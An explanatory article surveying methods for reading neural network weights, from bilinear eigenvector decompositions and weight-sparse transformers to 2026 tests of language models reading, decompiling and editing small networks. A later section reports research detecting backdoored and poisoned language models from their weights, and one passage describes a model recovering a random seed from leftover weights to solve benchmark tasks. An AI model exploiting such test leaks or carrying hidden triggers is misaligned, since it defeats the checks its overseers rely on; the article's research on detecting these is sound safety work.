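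Harmonic loss cleared the speckle from Baek and colleagues' MNIST pictures while accuracy barely changed. But neither the harmonic network nor the ordinary one had a hidden layer, and the weights of such networks look like blurred digits even without harmonic loss. In the digit classifier, harmonic loss would apply directly only to the 160 weights into the outputs. It would turn them into ten typical patterns of activation over the last hidden layer, and a reader would still have to find out what that layer's 16 units respond to.

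Baek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on five small puzzles, such as modular addition and family trees. They judged these networks by their embeddings (the list of numbers a network stores for each input symbol), not by their hidden units. For addition, the embeddings of networks trained with harmonic loss formed a near-perfect circle in almost every run. They also trained a small language model with harmonic loss, and its embeddings for sets like "jump, jumped, fasten, fastened" came closer to forming parallelograms than an ordinary model's. Its learning rate was ten times higher than the ordinary model's, so the loss function may not fully explain the difference. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) has since tested other measures of distance on images and text.

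### Multiplying instead of cutting off

Pearce and colleagues changed the hidden units themselves. Instead of cutting off one weighted sum at zero, a unit in their bilinear MLP multiplies two weighted sums together:

h = (w·x)(v·x)

If pₐ is the weight from hidden unit a to an output, that output is

y = Σₐ pₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx

Here Q is a square table with a row and a column for every input. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly the product xᵢxⱼ counts toward the output. Because no unit ever switches off, one table per output works for every image, whereas the ReLU layer in the digit classifier needs up to 65,536 composite pictures.

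A table for 784 pixels has 614,656 entries, which nobody could read. Linear algebra offers a way to summarise it. Only the symmetric part of Q affects the output, and any symmetric table can be rewritten in terms of its eigenvectors e₁, e₂, …, which are directions at right angles to one another, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …:

y = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector has one number per pixel, so it can be drawn as an image. The size of its eigenvalue shows how strongly it affects the output, and the sign shows whether it raises or lowers the output. The output is a sum of terms, one for each eigenvector, so a reader can study them one at a time.

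XOR makes a good small example. Here are two bilinear networks for it:

- One unit: h = (x1 − x2)(x1 − x2), and y = h
- Two units: h1 = x1(x1 − x2), h2 = x2(x2 − x1), and y = h1 + h2

Both multiply out to x1² − 2x1x2 + x2², so both have the same table:

| Q | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −1 |
| x2 | −1 | 1 |

Its eigenvectors are (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2, and (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0. The output is therefore 2 × ((x1 − x2)/√2)², which equals (x1 − x2)². The eigenvectors are the same even though the hidden units differ.

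XOR also constrains a bilinear layer more than it constrained a ReLU network. The outputs of 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) fix the table's two diagonal entries at 1, and the output of 0 at (1, 1) then fixes the other two at −1. Every bilinear layer without biases that solves XOR therefore computes (x1 − x2)², which is 0 at (0.5, 0.5), where the counting and comparing networks disagreed. The data won't fix the table in this way for digits, because a symmetric table for 784 pixels has 307,720 independent entries and MNIST has only 70,000 images.

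### Eigenvectors that look like pen strokes

On MNIST, Pearce and colleagues calculated eigenvectors for each digit and drew them over the pixels. The top ones look like strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative ones are harder to read, but one responds to an upward curve at the top right, which a 5 lacks.

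Few of the eigenvectors matter. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier account of the method, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten per digit and lost less than 1% in accuracy. The top eigenvectors are also stable across training runs. Between runs from different random starts, the top eigenvector for a digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions.

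These pictures can explain particular answers. In one case, the network classified a 2 as a 7 because the digit's flat top and straight slanting stroke activated the top eigenvector for 7 more than the eigenvectors for 2, which respond to curves. In another, a badly drawn 5 got about equal support for 5, 6 and 8, but the network still classified it as a 5 because the negative eigenvectors counted least against 5.

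A network's training, as well as its design, affects how easy it is to read. Without extra measures, the eigenvectors put large values on pixels near the border that rarely have ink. Adding random noise to the images fixed this, presumably because noise gives every pixel a value, which makes unneeded weights on these pixels harmful. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, adding noise before each layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay alone removed fine speckle but lowered accuracy. Combining noise and weight decay gave the cleanest pictures, with the same accuracy as using neither. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, hardly changed the pictures.

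So the unreadable weights didn't improve accuracy, and nothing in ordinary training discouraged them. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from multiplication. A fair comparison would need a ReLU network trained with the same noise, and its first-layer pictures might get smoother too.

An eigenvector can still have more than one meaning. Because each term is squared, an image scores highly if it matches the positive part of the picture or the negative part, but not both. For example, one eigenvector for the digit 1 shows a 1 at one slant in its positive part and at another slant in its negative part. Some eigenvectors make sense only together. In one network, the images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines across the middle, and probably cancelled this mistake.

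The cleanest result concerns the rule that Casper planted in his MNIST challenge. Pearce and colleagues' method doesn't work on the challenge's convolutional network, so they trained their own bilinear network on the rule. They then decomposed the difference between its two outputs and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest close to zero. The matching eigenvector showed the target digit in one colour and its surroundings in the other, so the rule was visible without any data or hints. However, the task suits the method unusually well, because Casper's rule accepts images that are very like or very unlike the target, and the square of one weighted sum is large for just those images.

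### More layers, and language models

Adding layers brings back much of the difficulty. With two bilinear layers, each eigenvector of the second layer has its own full set of eigenvectors in the first. A model 300 numbers wide would therefore have 90,000 pictures per digit, and a third layer would bring that to 27 million. *Weight-based Decomposition* says the approach probably won't scale to large models without improvement. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) says the table for a whole deep network can take too much computing power to build, though it splits into smaller tables, one per layer.

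The two-layer MNIST network was more manageable than the figure of 90,000 pictures suggests, because each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive branch responded to sharp lines found in a 6, while part of the negative branch responded to vague 6-like shapes. The researchers suspect that this penalises digits that only roughly resemble a 6.

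In language models, nobody knows in advance which output directions are meaningful, so Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, they found a feature that is active on words like "not" and makes words like "good" more likely. It requires both a negation and a negative mood. Two eigenvectors captured this fairly well. When the feature was active, their approximation had a correlation of 0.76 with its activation. They picked this example for its clarity, but the pattern held in models with up to 335 million parameters, where two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

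That figure depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one test, training an autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although standard measures of the autoencoder's quality barely changed. The method also loses its main advantage here, since it no longer needs only the weights. A sparse autoencoder has to learn its features from data.

The design change reduces performance only slightly. For the same training time, bilinear language models did about as well as models with SwiGLU, a popular activation rule, though the SwiGLU models needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the same loss. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its activation rule, which left its loss only about 0.05 higher than ordinary extra training did. Few researchers have followed this up. *Tensor Methods for Language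 Models* (2026), a survey, discusses three substantive works on interpretability, including the paper by Pearce and colleagues.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reduced the number of connections by training transformers to predict Python code with most of their weights held at zero. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if it is useful.

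At that rate the digit classifier would have only 13 weights, so sparse networks have to be much wider than ordinary ones. But each unit has few connections to read. If every unit in the digit classifier had just four incoming weights, each output would depend on at most 64 routes from the pixels, instead of 200,704. A unit with so few connections also can't easily take part in a representation spread over a whole layer.

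To test whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when everything outside it was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction error.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One unit in the first hidden layer is active on any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The model performed much worse on the tasks when the circuits were removed and the rest was kept.

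Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the researchers expected a long nested list to make the model close the brackets incorrectly. It did, and it caused errors in dense models of similar ability too. This correct prediction is better evidence for their explanation than a tidy diagram. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

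Making a model of fixed size sparser makes it less capable. Larger sparse models are more capable and have smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same capability, partly because graphics chips are fastest on solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

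Using a sparse model to explain a dense one might take less compute. Gao and colleagues trained the two side by side, with learned maps between their activations. They changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and applied the change to the dense model through these maps, which made the dense model far more likely to produce a single quote. They call these results preliminary. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits an existing model's weights into sparse factors, without using a second model.

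### Whether the small circuits are real

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. He then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 units and channels that was over 95% accurate, compared with about ten for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Since the search can find a circuit for a task the model never learned, it may also misdescribe how the model does real tasks.

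Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori's search used only sentences in which the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to Leo's sex or by the shortcut of choosing the opposite of Mia's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target, and many of those circuits were almost always wrong on same-sex pairs.

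Drori blames the search, not sparse training. He also set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and he thinks averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then used an AI model to generate short rules for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To check a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applied. The weight passed if this restored at least 75% of its effect, and if putting it back everywhere else restored no more than 25%. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed reliably on new text.

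| Model | Weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two story models came from Drori and share an architecture and data, so they are the closest thing here to a controlled experiment. Sparse training made a nonzero weight about six times as likely to have a short description, but about 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still lacked one. The descriptions were rules that could refer only to nearby words, so some of those weights may have a meaning the rules couldn't express. A rule also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does.

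### One curve for each input

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people shouldn't use opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She says an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. She also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities like age or number of previous arrests. When many different models fit such data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. The bilinear networks on MNIST are consistent with this argument, since the ones with clean eigenvectors were as accurate as the ones without.

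Neural additive models are a design in this spirit. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, define them as

f(x) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each fᵢ is a small neural network that receives a single input. The weights inside these networks may be as unreadable as any others, but this hardly matters, because a function of one input can be plotted as a curve. A bank could look up how an applicant's income and debts each changed the score.

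People usually plot the curves from a sample of points, but Bassan and colleagues show that a narrow dip between two points can be deep enough to reverse a decision. They instead prove how low each curve can go near a given input. The number of checks needed to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the model's answer then grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, while for ordinary networks it can grow exponentially.

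The design is limited because no input can change the effect of another. For any additive model, f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) equals f(1, 0) + f(0, 1), because both sides add the same four values and two copies of β. For XOR, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2, so no choice of curves can compute it.

Digits have the same problem, because the meaning of ink at one pixel depends on the ink around it. If every pixel were pure black or pure white, each curve would have only two points, and a straight line could replace it. The additive model would then be no better than a network with no hidden layer, though grey pixels might help a little.

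Other interpretable image networks work with parts or concepts that people recognise. Pearce and colleagues object that these networks typically need labelled examples of each concept and lose some accuracy, because they can't learn whichever concepts work best. The additive model can also be given a function for every pair of inputs. This lets it compute XOR, but 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs, far too many to plot. A bilinear layer also has a term for every pair of pixels, and it is readable only because a few eigenvectors happen to summarise nearly all of them.

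## Tests of how much people and AI models can read from weights

People who need to understand a network usually have no say in how it was trained and have to work with the weights they get. To test a method of reading weights, researchers plant a known rule in the training data and check whether the method finds it.

### Formulas that rank the inputs

Ecologists who model data with small networks want to know which inputs matter most. In the early 2000s they mostly used Garson's algorithm, from 1991. As R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013) explains, it tallies the weights on every route from an input through the hidden layer to the output, then scales the total against those of the other inputs. It uses only the sizes of the weights, so it can't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. A rival, the connection weight approach, keeps the signs:

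importance of input i = Σⱼ wⱼᵢvⱼ

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output.

In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested the common methods on simulated data, where they knew the true importance of every input. The connection weight approach gave rankings with an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm scored lowest.

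The signs matter because routes can cancel. Suppose an input reaches the output through two hidden units that are always on, with weights of 2 and 3 on one route and 2 and −3 on the other. The products are 6 and −6, so the input has no effect. The connection weight approach correctly gives it an importance of 0, while Garson's algorithm ignores the signs and gives it a positive importance.

But the connection weight approach can also fail. It uses the same product, W2 times W1, that gave a blank picture for the comparing network, so it rates both of that network's inputs at 0, even though the output depends entirely on them. Garson's algorithm correctly rates them equal. The connection weight approach's score of 0.92 may therefore not carry over to networks in which an input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it.

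*An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) proposes scrambling one input at a time and measuring how much worse the network predicts. This method would detect both inputs of the comparing network, but it requires running the network instead of reading its weights, a distinction that became important in the tests of 2026.

### Naming a game from 17,253 numbers

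In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, the raw weights of four small networks that play simple video games, and asked which game each network had learned (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra had no fixed formula to follow, had no tools and couldn't run the networks, but it got all four right. Its confidence was 99% for Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to keep a ball in play. Takehi and colleagues described Astra's ability as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". They call this sort of work weight-space programming, a term that also covers repairing networks and writing new ones.

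A team at the Alan Turing Institute in London started checking these claims the next day. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 runs. Both models fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the values within each weight matrix, so they had been using the weights. But the team concluded that they were mostly using the first layer.

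That layer is unusually easy to read. Each game uses a 10-by-10 grid, and the network receives five numbers per cell, for the player, moving objects, rewards, obstacles and the previous frame. The prompt specifies what each number represents. The 500 inputs feed 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 parameters connect a known kind of object in a known place to the first hidden layer.

Goedecke (2026, *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*) turned those 16,000 weights into heatmaps with three lines of Python. Each input stands for one kind of object in one cell, and the code measures the overall size of the 32 weights leaving it. Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom row, and Pac-Man's maze is just as easy to spot. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the four games from the maps. That seems right to anyone who knows the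 games, although this is his opinion rather than a test result.

The maps work because inputs that are never active keep their starting weights, which is also why the digit classifier's border looks speckled. In the game networks those starting weights are small, so the cells that the game uses stand out. The same map of the digit classifier would probably be much less useful, because it would mark the pixels where ink appears, and all ten digits occupy roughly the same area in the middle.

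Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. In another, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. In the third, the player stays on the middle row and fires up or down at targets. They gave Astra each network's weights three times.

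| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | The nine holes, the danger in some of them, and the name of the game | That doing nothing hits the mole |
| Asteroid | The route down past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row | That the target fires the hazards |
| Shooter | The rows where the player and targets appear and, in one run, that "up" and "down" fire | That missed shots wrap around the screen |

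Astra evidently read the layout rather than guessing it. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for ten million steps instead of a billion, used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six, but called the game a treasure hunt. In its one successful run on the shooter, it reasoned that if the player never leaves the middle row and "up" and "down" still have strong weights, those actions must do something other than move, and it gave this 64% confidence. In all three asteroid runs it answered "Frogger", a familiar game with a similar layout.

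The original report also included three small image generators, and Astra named the shape each one draws. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that the last layer of such a network connects hidden units directly to pixels, so its weights are close to pictures. Here too, Astra succeeded where the weights connect directly to something people can recognise.

### Networks that Astra wrote

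Astra can also write a network from scratch by choosing every weight in a single reply, without running anything. Its network for a miniature version of Breakout has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are nonzero, and the network uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first hidden layer. The weights into the second layer have values in the hundreds, so the units there act as on/off switches.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate this network back into ordinary code. Both models had the game's rules and could analyse the network's weights with Python, but were told not to run it. Each wrote a program in a few minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Two hidden units track the ball's direction, four others calculate where it will come down, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Nothing in the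 network responds to the bricks.

A network did not have to play well to be decompiled. The two models also decompiled a network written by an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, that scored about one point at Breakout, and their programs matched it in every state tested, including its mistakes. These networks are readable because their writer chose a function for each unit before setting its weights. Training does not assign functions to units, and it makes nearly all the weights in a network of this kind nonzero, with a median size of about 0.08. Even in sparse trained networks, most weights have no short description.

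The digit task shows how much the result depends on having a rule to write down. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a classifier of MNIST digits with two hidden layers of 32 units, close to the running example. Astra couldn't see any images. Its three networks classified 49.6% of test images correctly on average. In each network, the first layer detects strokes, loops and ink in certain regions, and the second compares the results with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. The networks recognised between 74% and 86% of 0s and 1s, but only about a fifth of 9s.

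Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0% right, and training a network of the same shape gets 96.7%. Much of the gap between Astra's score and 82.0% is probably due to data, because the averages come from real handwriting that Astra never saw. The 14.7-point gap between the averages and the trained network is more relevant here, because the averages are easy to inspect, while nobody has managed to put into words what the trained weights do to gain those extra points. Astra's design, with strokes in the first layer and whole digits built from them, is also close to what 3Blue1Brown had hoped its network's hidden layers would learn. The design works, but not very well, so training was unlikely to settle on it.

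### Class names that aren't in the weights

In the game tests, Astra's prompt included the meaning of every input. Ahmed (2026) removed most of that help in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of small convolutional image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each. The prompt labelled the input channels as red, green and blue but didn't name the classes or the dataset, and the model had no tools.

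The model made some impressive deductions, such as correctly inferring that certain networks had trained for only about three steps. These networks contain layers that keep a running record of how much their inputs vary. The record starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each training step, so after three steps 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value is left. The model based its inference on stored values near 0.729.

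It also recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 90% confidence. In the dataset's usual numbering, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. The model found seven hidden units whose outgoing weights separate exactly these groups. When Ahmed asked for the classes, it named them all correctly, but said the names could not have come from the weights alone: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

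Ahmed tested this by renumbering the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which didn't change the network's accuracy. The model found the split in its new position but still concluded that the groups matched the standard order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, including the automobile and the truck, which it took for a deer and a horse.

Another network sorts satellite images of land into six types with 99.57% accuracy. The model described it, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs. The model correctly found a feature that responds to dark green and favours output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" instead of "trees".

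Class names are kept in a list outside the network, so a reader with only the weights has to work out what kind of image raises each output by following the calculation through the middle layers. The model reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the ones in between. Ahmed ran most conditions once, and doing this much arithmetic without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. The renumbering test is still persuasive because prior knowledge of CIFAR-10 explains the wrong answers so exactly.

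A benchmark can correct for this kind of knowledge by measuring it. Moreira and Lumburovska (2026), in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, have AI models answer each reading question once without seeing any weights. If those answers have an average quality b and a later answer with the weights has quality q, both between 0 and 1, the score is

100 × (q − b) / (1 − b)

with anything below zero counted as zero. A model that could guess its way to 0.5 and reached 0.75 with the weights would score 50. The questions concern small language models, and include which data a model saw in later training and which of two near-identical models hides a planted behaviour. The best agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 51.0 across the whole benchmark, which also includes editing tasks.

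### Reading the weights or running the network

The most widely reported of the MIT experiments tested editing weights as well as reading them. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics without training it. Astra found that the model often got stuck repeating itself, and fixed this by editing 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. For this task, however, Astra could write and run code and could run the model 50 times. Maier adds that the edit removed an obstacle and gave the model no new mathematical ability.

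The AI models tested had trouble telling from weights whether a skill was blocked or missing. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) included five tasks in which a model had to decide whether an edit could bring out a skill or whether the network never had it. Three Claude models scored about 0.5, the score expected from guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. On ten tasks that involved identifying facts about a network, such as what it had been trained to do, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93.

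Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested separately how much reading the weights and running the network help. Like Olden and colleagues, they used simulated data with known rules. Their networks predict whether a patient with bleeding around the brain will die within a month. Ten of the inputs are made-up laboratory values, and the planted rules concern only these, so medical knowledge can't help. One rule raises the risk once a certain value passes 6, and another raises it only when two values are both high. The table shows how often Astra recovered the planted rule.

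| What Astra had | Weights in the network | Rule recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, no tools | 353 | 12 of 12 runs |
| The weights, no tools | 1,217 | 5 of 6 |
| The weights, no tools | 3,457 | 4 of 6 |
| A calculator and the weights | 353 to 38,401 | 27 of 27 |
| A calculator and the network's outputs only | 3,457 and 38,401 | 12 of 12 |

Without tools, Astra was limited by arithmetic. When it couldn't finish the calculation it had planned, it worked out the slopes for one average patient and used them for everybody. The slopes were correct for that patient but could be badly wrong for others, as they would be in the comparing network.

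Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half of those units, which leaves a tanh network's function unchanged. Astra still found the same rules, with almost the same strengths. This supports the earlier conclusion that reordering and similar symmetries explain little of a network's opacity.

For readers with a calculator, seeing the weights made no measurable difference. These networks have 20 inputs and fairly smooth outputs, so a few well-chosen experiments show most of what they do. Choosing experiments for the digit classifier, which has 784 input pixels, would be much harder. A reader who works only from outputs also learns which rule the network follows but not how its hidden units carry it out.

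### What the weights settle and what they leave open

WEBench, a larger benchmark from Stanford, shows more precisely where reading weights fails. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 210 kinds of task on small networks, such as finding a fault, merging two networks or proving a property. Astra could write and run its own programs to analyse the weights. It could not train anything or adjust an answer to reduce a measured error, and it could run a network at most 50 times. Each kind of task had at least three instances, usually with different networks, and Astra tried each instance once. WEBench counts an unsolved instance as a failure only if someone has shown that a method within the rules solves it.

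| What determines the right answer | Instances | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 | 448 |
| The weights and a statistical model given in the task | 271 | 256 |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra doesn't see | 742 | 514 |

One task in the first row uses a network of about 20 units that contains six counters. Astra had to find after how many steps each output starts to repeat. The answer could exceed 10 trillion, but a single run covered only 1,024 steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and used number theory to combine the periods. For example, two counters with periods of 6 and 35 return to their starting point together after 210 steps. Astra passed all 20 instances without running the network.

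Of the 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. The other two came from a task in which Astra had to write a photograph classifier from the names of the classes. But Astra failed only 6% of the instances with trained weights when the answer didn't depend on unseen data, compared with 31% when it did.

The reason is that weights define what a network would do on every possible input, but not which inputs will occur. In one of the failed tasks, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a dog-breed classifier so that two similar breeds became one class, without seeing any photographs. It gave the new class the average of the two breeds' weights. Suppose the weights for the two breeds are (4, 0) and (0, 4), a photograph of the first breed produces the features (1, 0), and some other class scores 3. The first breed originally scores 4 and beats that class, but the merged class has weights (2,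 2), so it scores only 2 and loses.

| Weights for the merged class | Score on the photograph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average: (2, 2) | 2 | The other class wins |
| Larger of each pair: (4, 4) | 4 | The merged class wins |

Averaging the weights would work if photographs usually activated both features, but each photograph shows only one of the breeds. Astra's version, which used the average, failed on all ten networks, while taking the larger weight worked on eight. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani added the hint that the features are never negative, Astra came up with taking the larger weight by itself and also succeeded on eight networks.

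In another task, half of the retrained units in each network did nothing useful on photographs, but the researchers had trained them to respond to artificial images. Astra had to choose which units to keep and judged them by their activity on images it had made up, so the useless units looked important. With the strongest version of this training, Astra passed only two of ten attempts.

These failures don't prove that the information was missing from the weights. In the unit-selection task, two short programs that use only the weights solved 29 of 30 attempts, by keeping the units that retraining had changed most. Sometimes a network even stores facts about its training data. Some have a layer that records the variance of each first-layer filter's output over all the training photographs. For a filter with weights w, that variance is

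wᵀΣw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the colour values the filter receives. With 96 filters, Astra had 96 equations and solved them for Σ. It used the result to adapt a classifier to photographs with missing colour values, and passed 49 of 50 instances without seeing one photograph. The digit classifier has no such layer.

A few early tasks leaked information in a different way. Training had left some weights at their starting values, as it does with weights connected to the border pixels of MNIST images. In 15 of 25 attempts, Astra used such weights to work out the seed of the random number generator that had produced them. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani discarded the instances Astra had solved this way and rebuilt the tasks.

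On 30 instances from ten tasks where Astra had done worst, Astra had passed 13 and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29. On the 15 instances that depended on unseen photographs, Astra had passed 1 and Astra 6.2 passed 14. Picking Astra's worst results exaggerates the improvement, since some of its failures would have been bad luck. But the improvement is still large, and it suggests that the first Astra often failed because it chose a poor method and didn't check it, rather than because no method could work.

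### Poisoned models

Safety researchers want to find hidden behaviour in a model without knowing what triggers it. Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them, so that they produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They gave Astra the weights of one clean model and one poisoned model as text files, told it that one was poisoned, and didn't let it run any code.

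Astra picked the right model in all ten runs when the poisoned examples were part of training from the start. When they were added in extra training at the end, it picked the right model in seven of ten runs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour in either case.

Astra misinterpreted real evidence. The weights for some rare symbols in the vocabulary had clearly been trained in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one. Astra took these symbols for the trigger, but the poisoned model's gibberish used the whole vocabulary, so the traces probably came from its output rather than the trigger.

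Harder versions gave weaker results. Astra had to identify which of two small add-ons made a language model lie or run a scam, and it was right in 23 of 32 cases. When the malicious add-on affected the model only after a keyword, Astra did no better than chance. The original MIT experiments had a similar failure. According to Maier, Astra was wrong in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two models flattered its users.

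### Readers trained for the job

General-purpose models are not trained to read weights, so a model trained for the task might do better. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider field of methods that treat weights as data. The work closest to the tests above is *Weight Oracles* (2026). Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt trained a language model with three billion parameters to read the weights of transformers with only about 2,000 parameters.

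Kabra and colleagues first trained a model to predict a small network's output from its weights and an input. When the model had to work through a whole fully connected block in one step, its accuracy stuck at 45%. The block adds its result to its input, so the model could reach 45% by looking at the input and ignoring the weights, and it had learned to do this. The researchers then split the calculation into five steps, so that the model only had to multiply by one set of weights at a time while ordinary code applied the nonlinear rules. Accuracy rose to 99% on networks the model hadn't seen. The model did learn to multiply by the weights, but anyone with the weights file can do the same multiplications exactly, so this skill doesn't make the network any less opaque.

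In the second stage, on diagnosis, Kabra and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about harmless faults, such as units that never switch on. They then tested it on networks with backdoors, which give a chosen answer when a trigger appears. They measured how often a backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, where guessing would give 0.5. The model scored 0.93 on the standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds, including some designed to be hard to find. Simple statistics of the weights did better than the model on one kind but fell to about chance on others.

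When the reader is set to catch 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, about 95% of the flagged networks would be clean. The reader responds to unusual weight patterns that tend to go with backdoors, without identifying what the backdoor does. It scored 0.73 instead of 0.81 on the mixed test when it was first trained to simulate networks, so learning to do a network's arithmetic didn't help it judge the network.

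iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* lists reasons why this will be hard to scale up. A language model with eight billion weights might accept 131,072 tokens of text at once, so at one weight per token it could take in only 0.0016% of a model its own size. Packing 4,096 weights into each token would raise that to just 6.7%. A shortage of training examples may be a worse problem. A reader learns from networks paired with correct explanations, and for large trained networks nobody has those explanations yet.

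## What has and has not been read in large language models

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes it. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2B the list has 2,304 numbers. Attention layers move information between token positions. Fully connected layers work on one position at a time and add their result to the list:

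new x = x + W2 φ(W1x + b1) + b2

Apart from some rescaling, this is a network with one hidden layer, like those in the earlier examples. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

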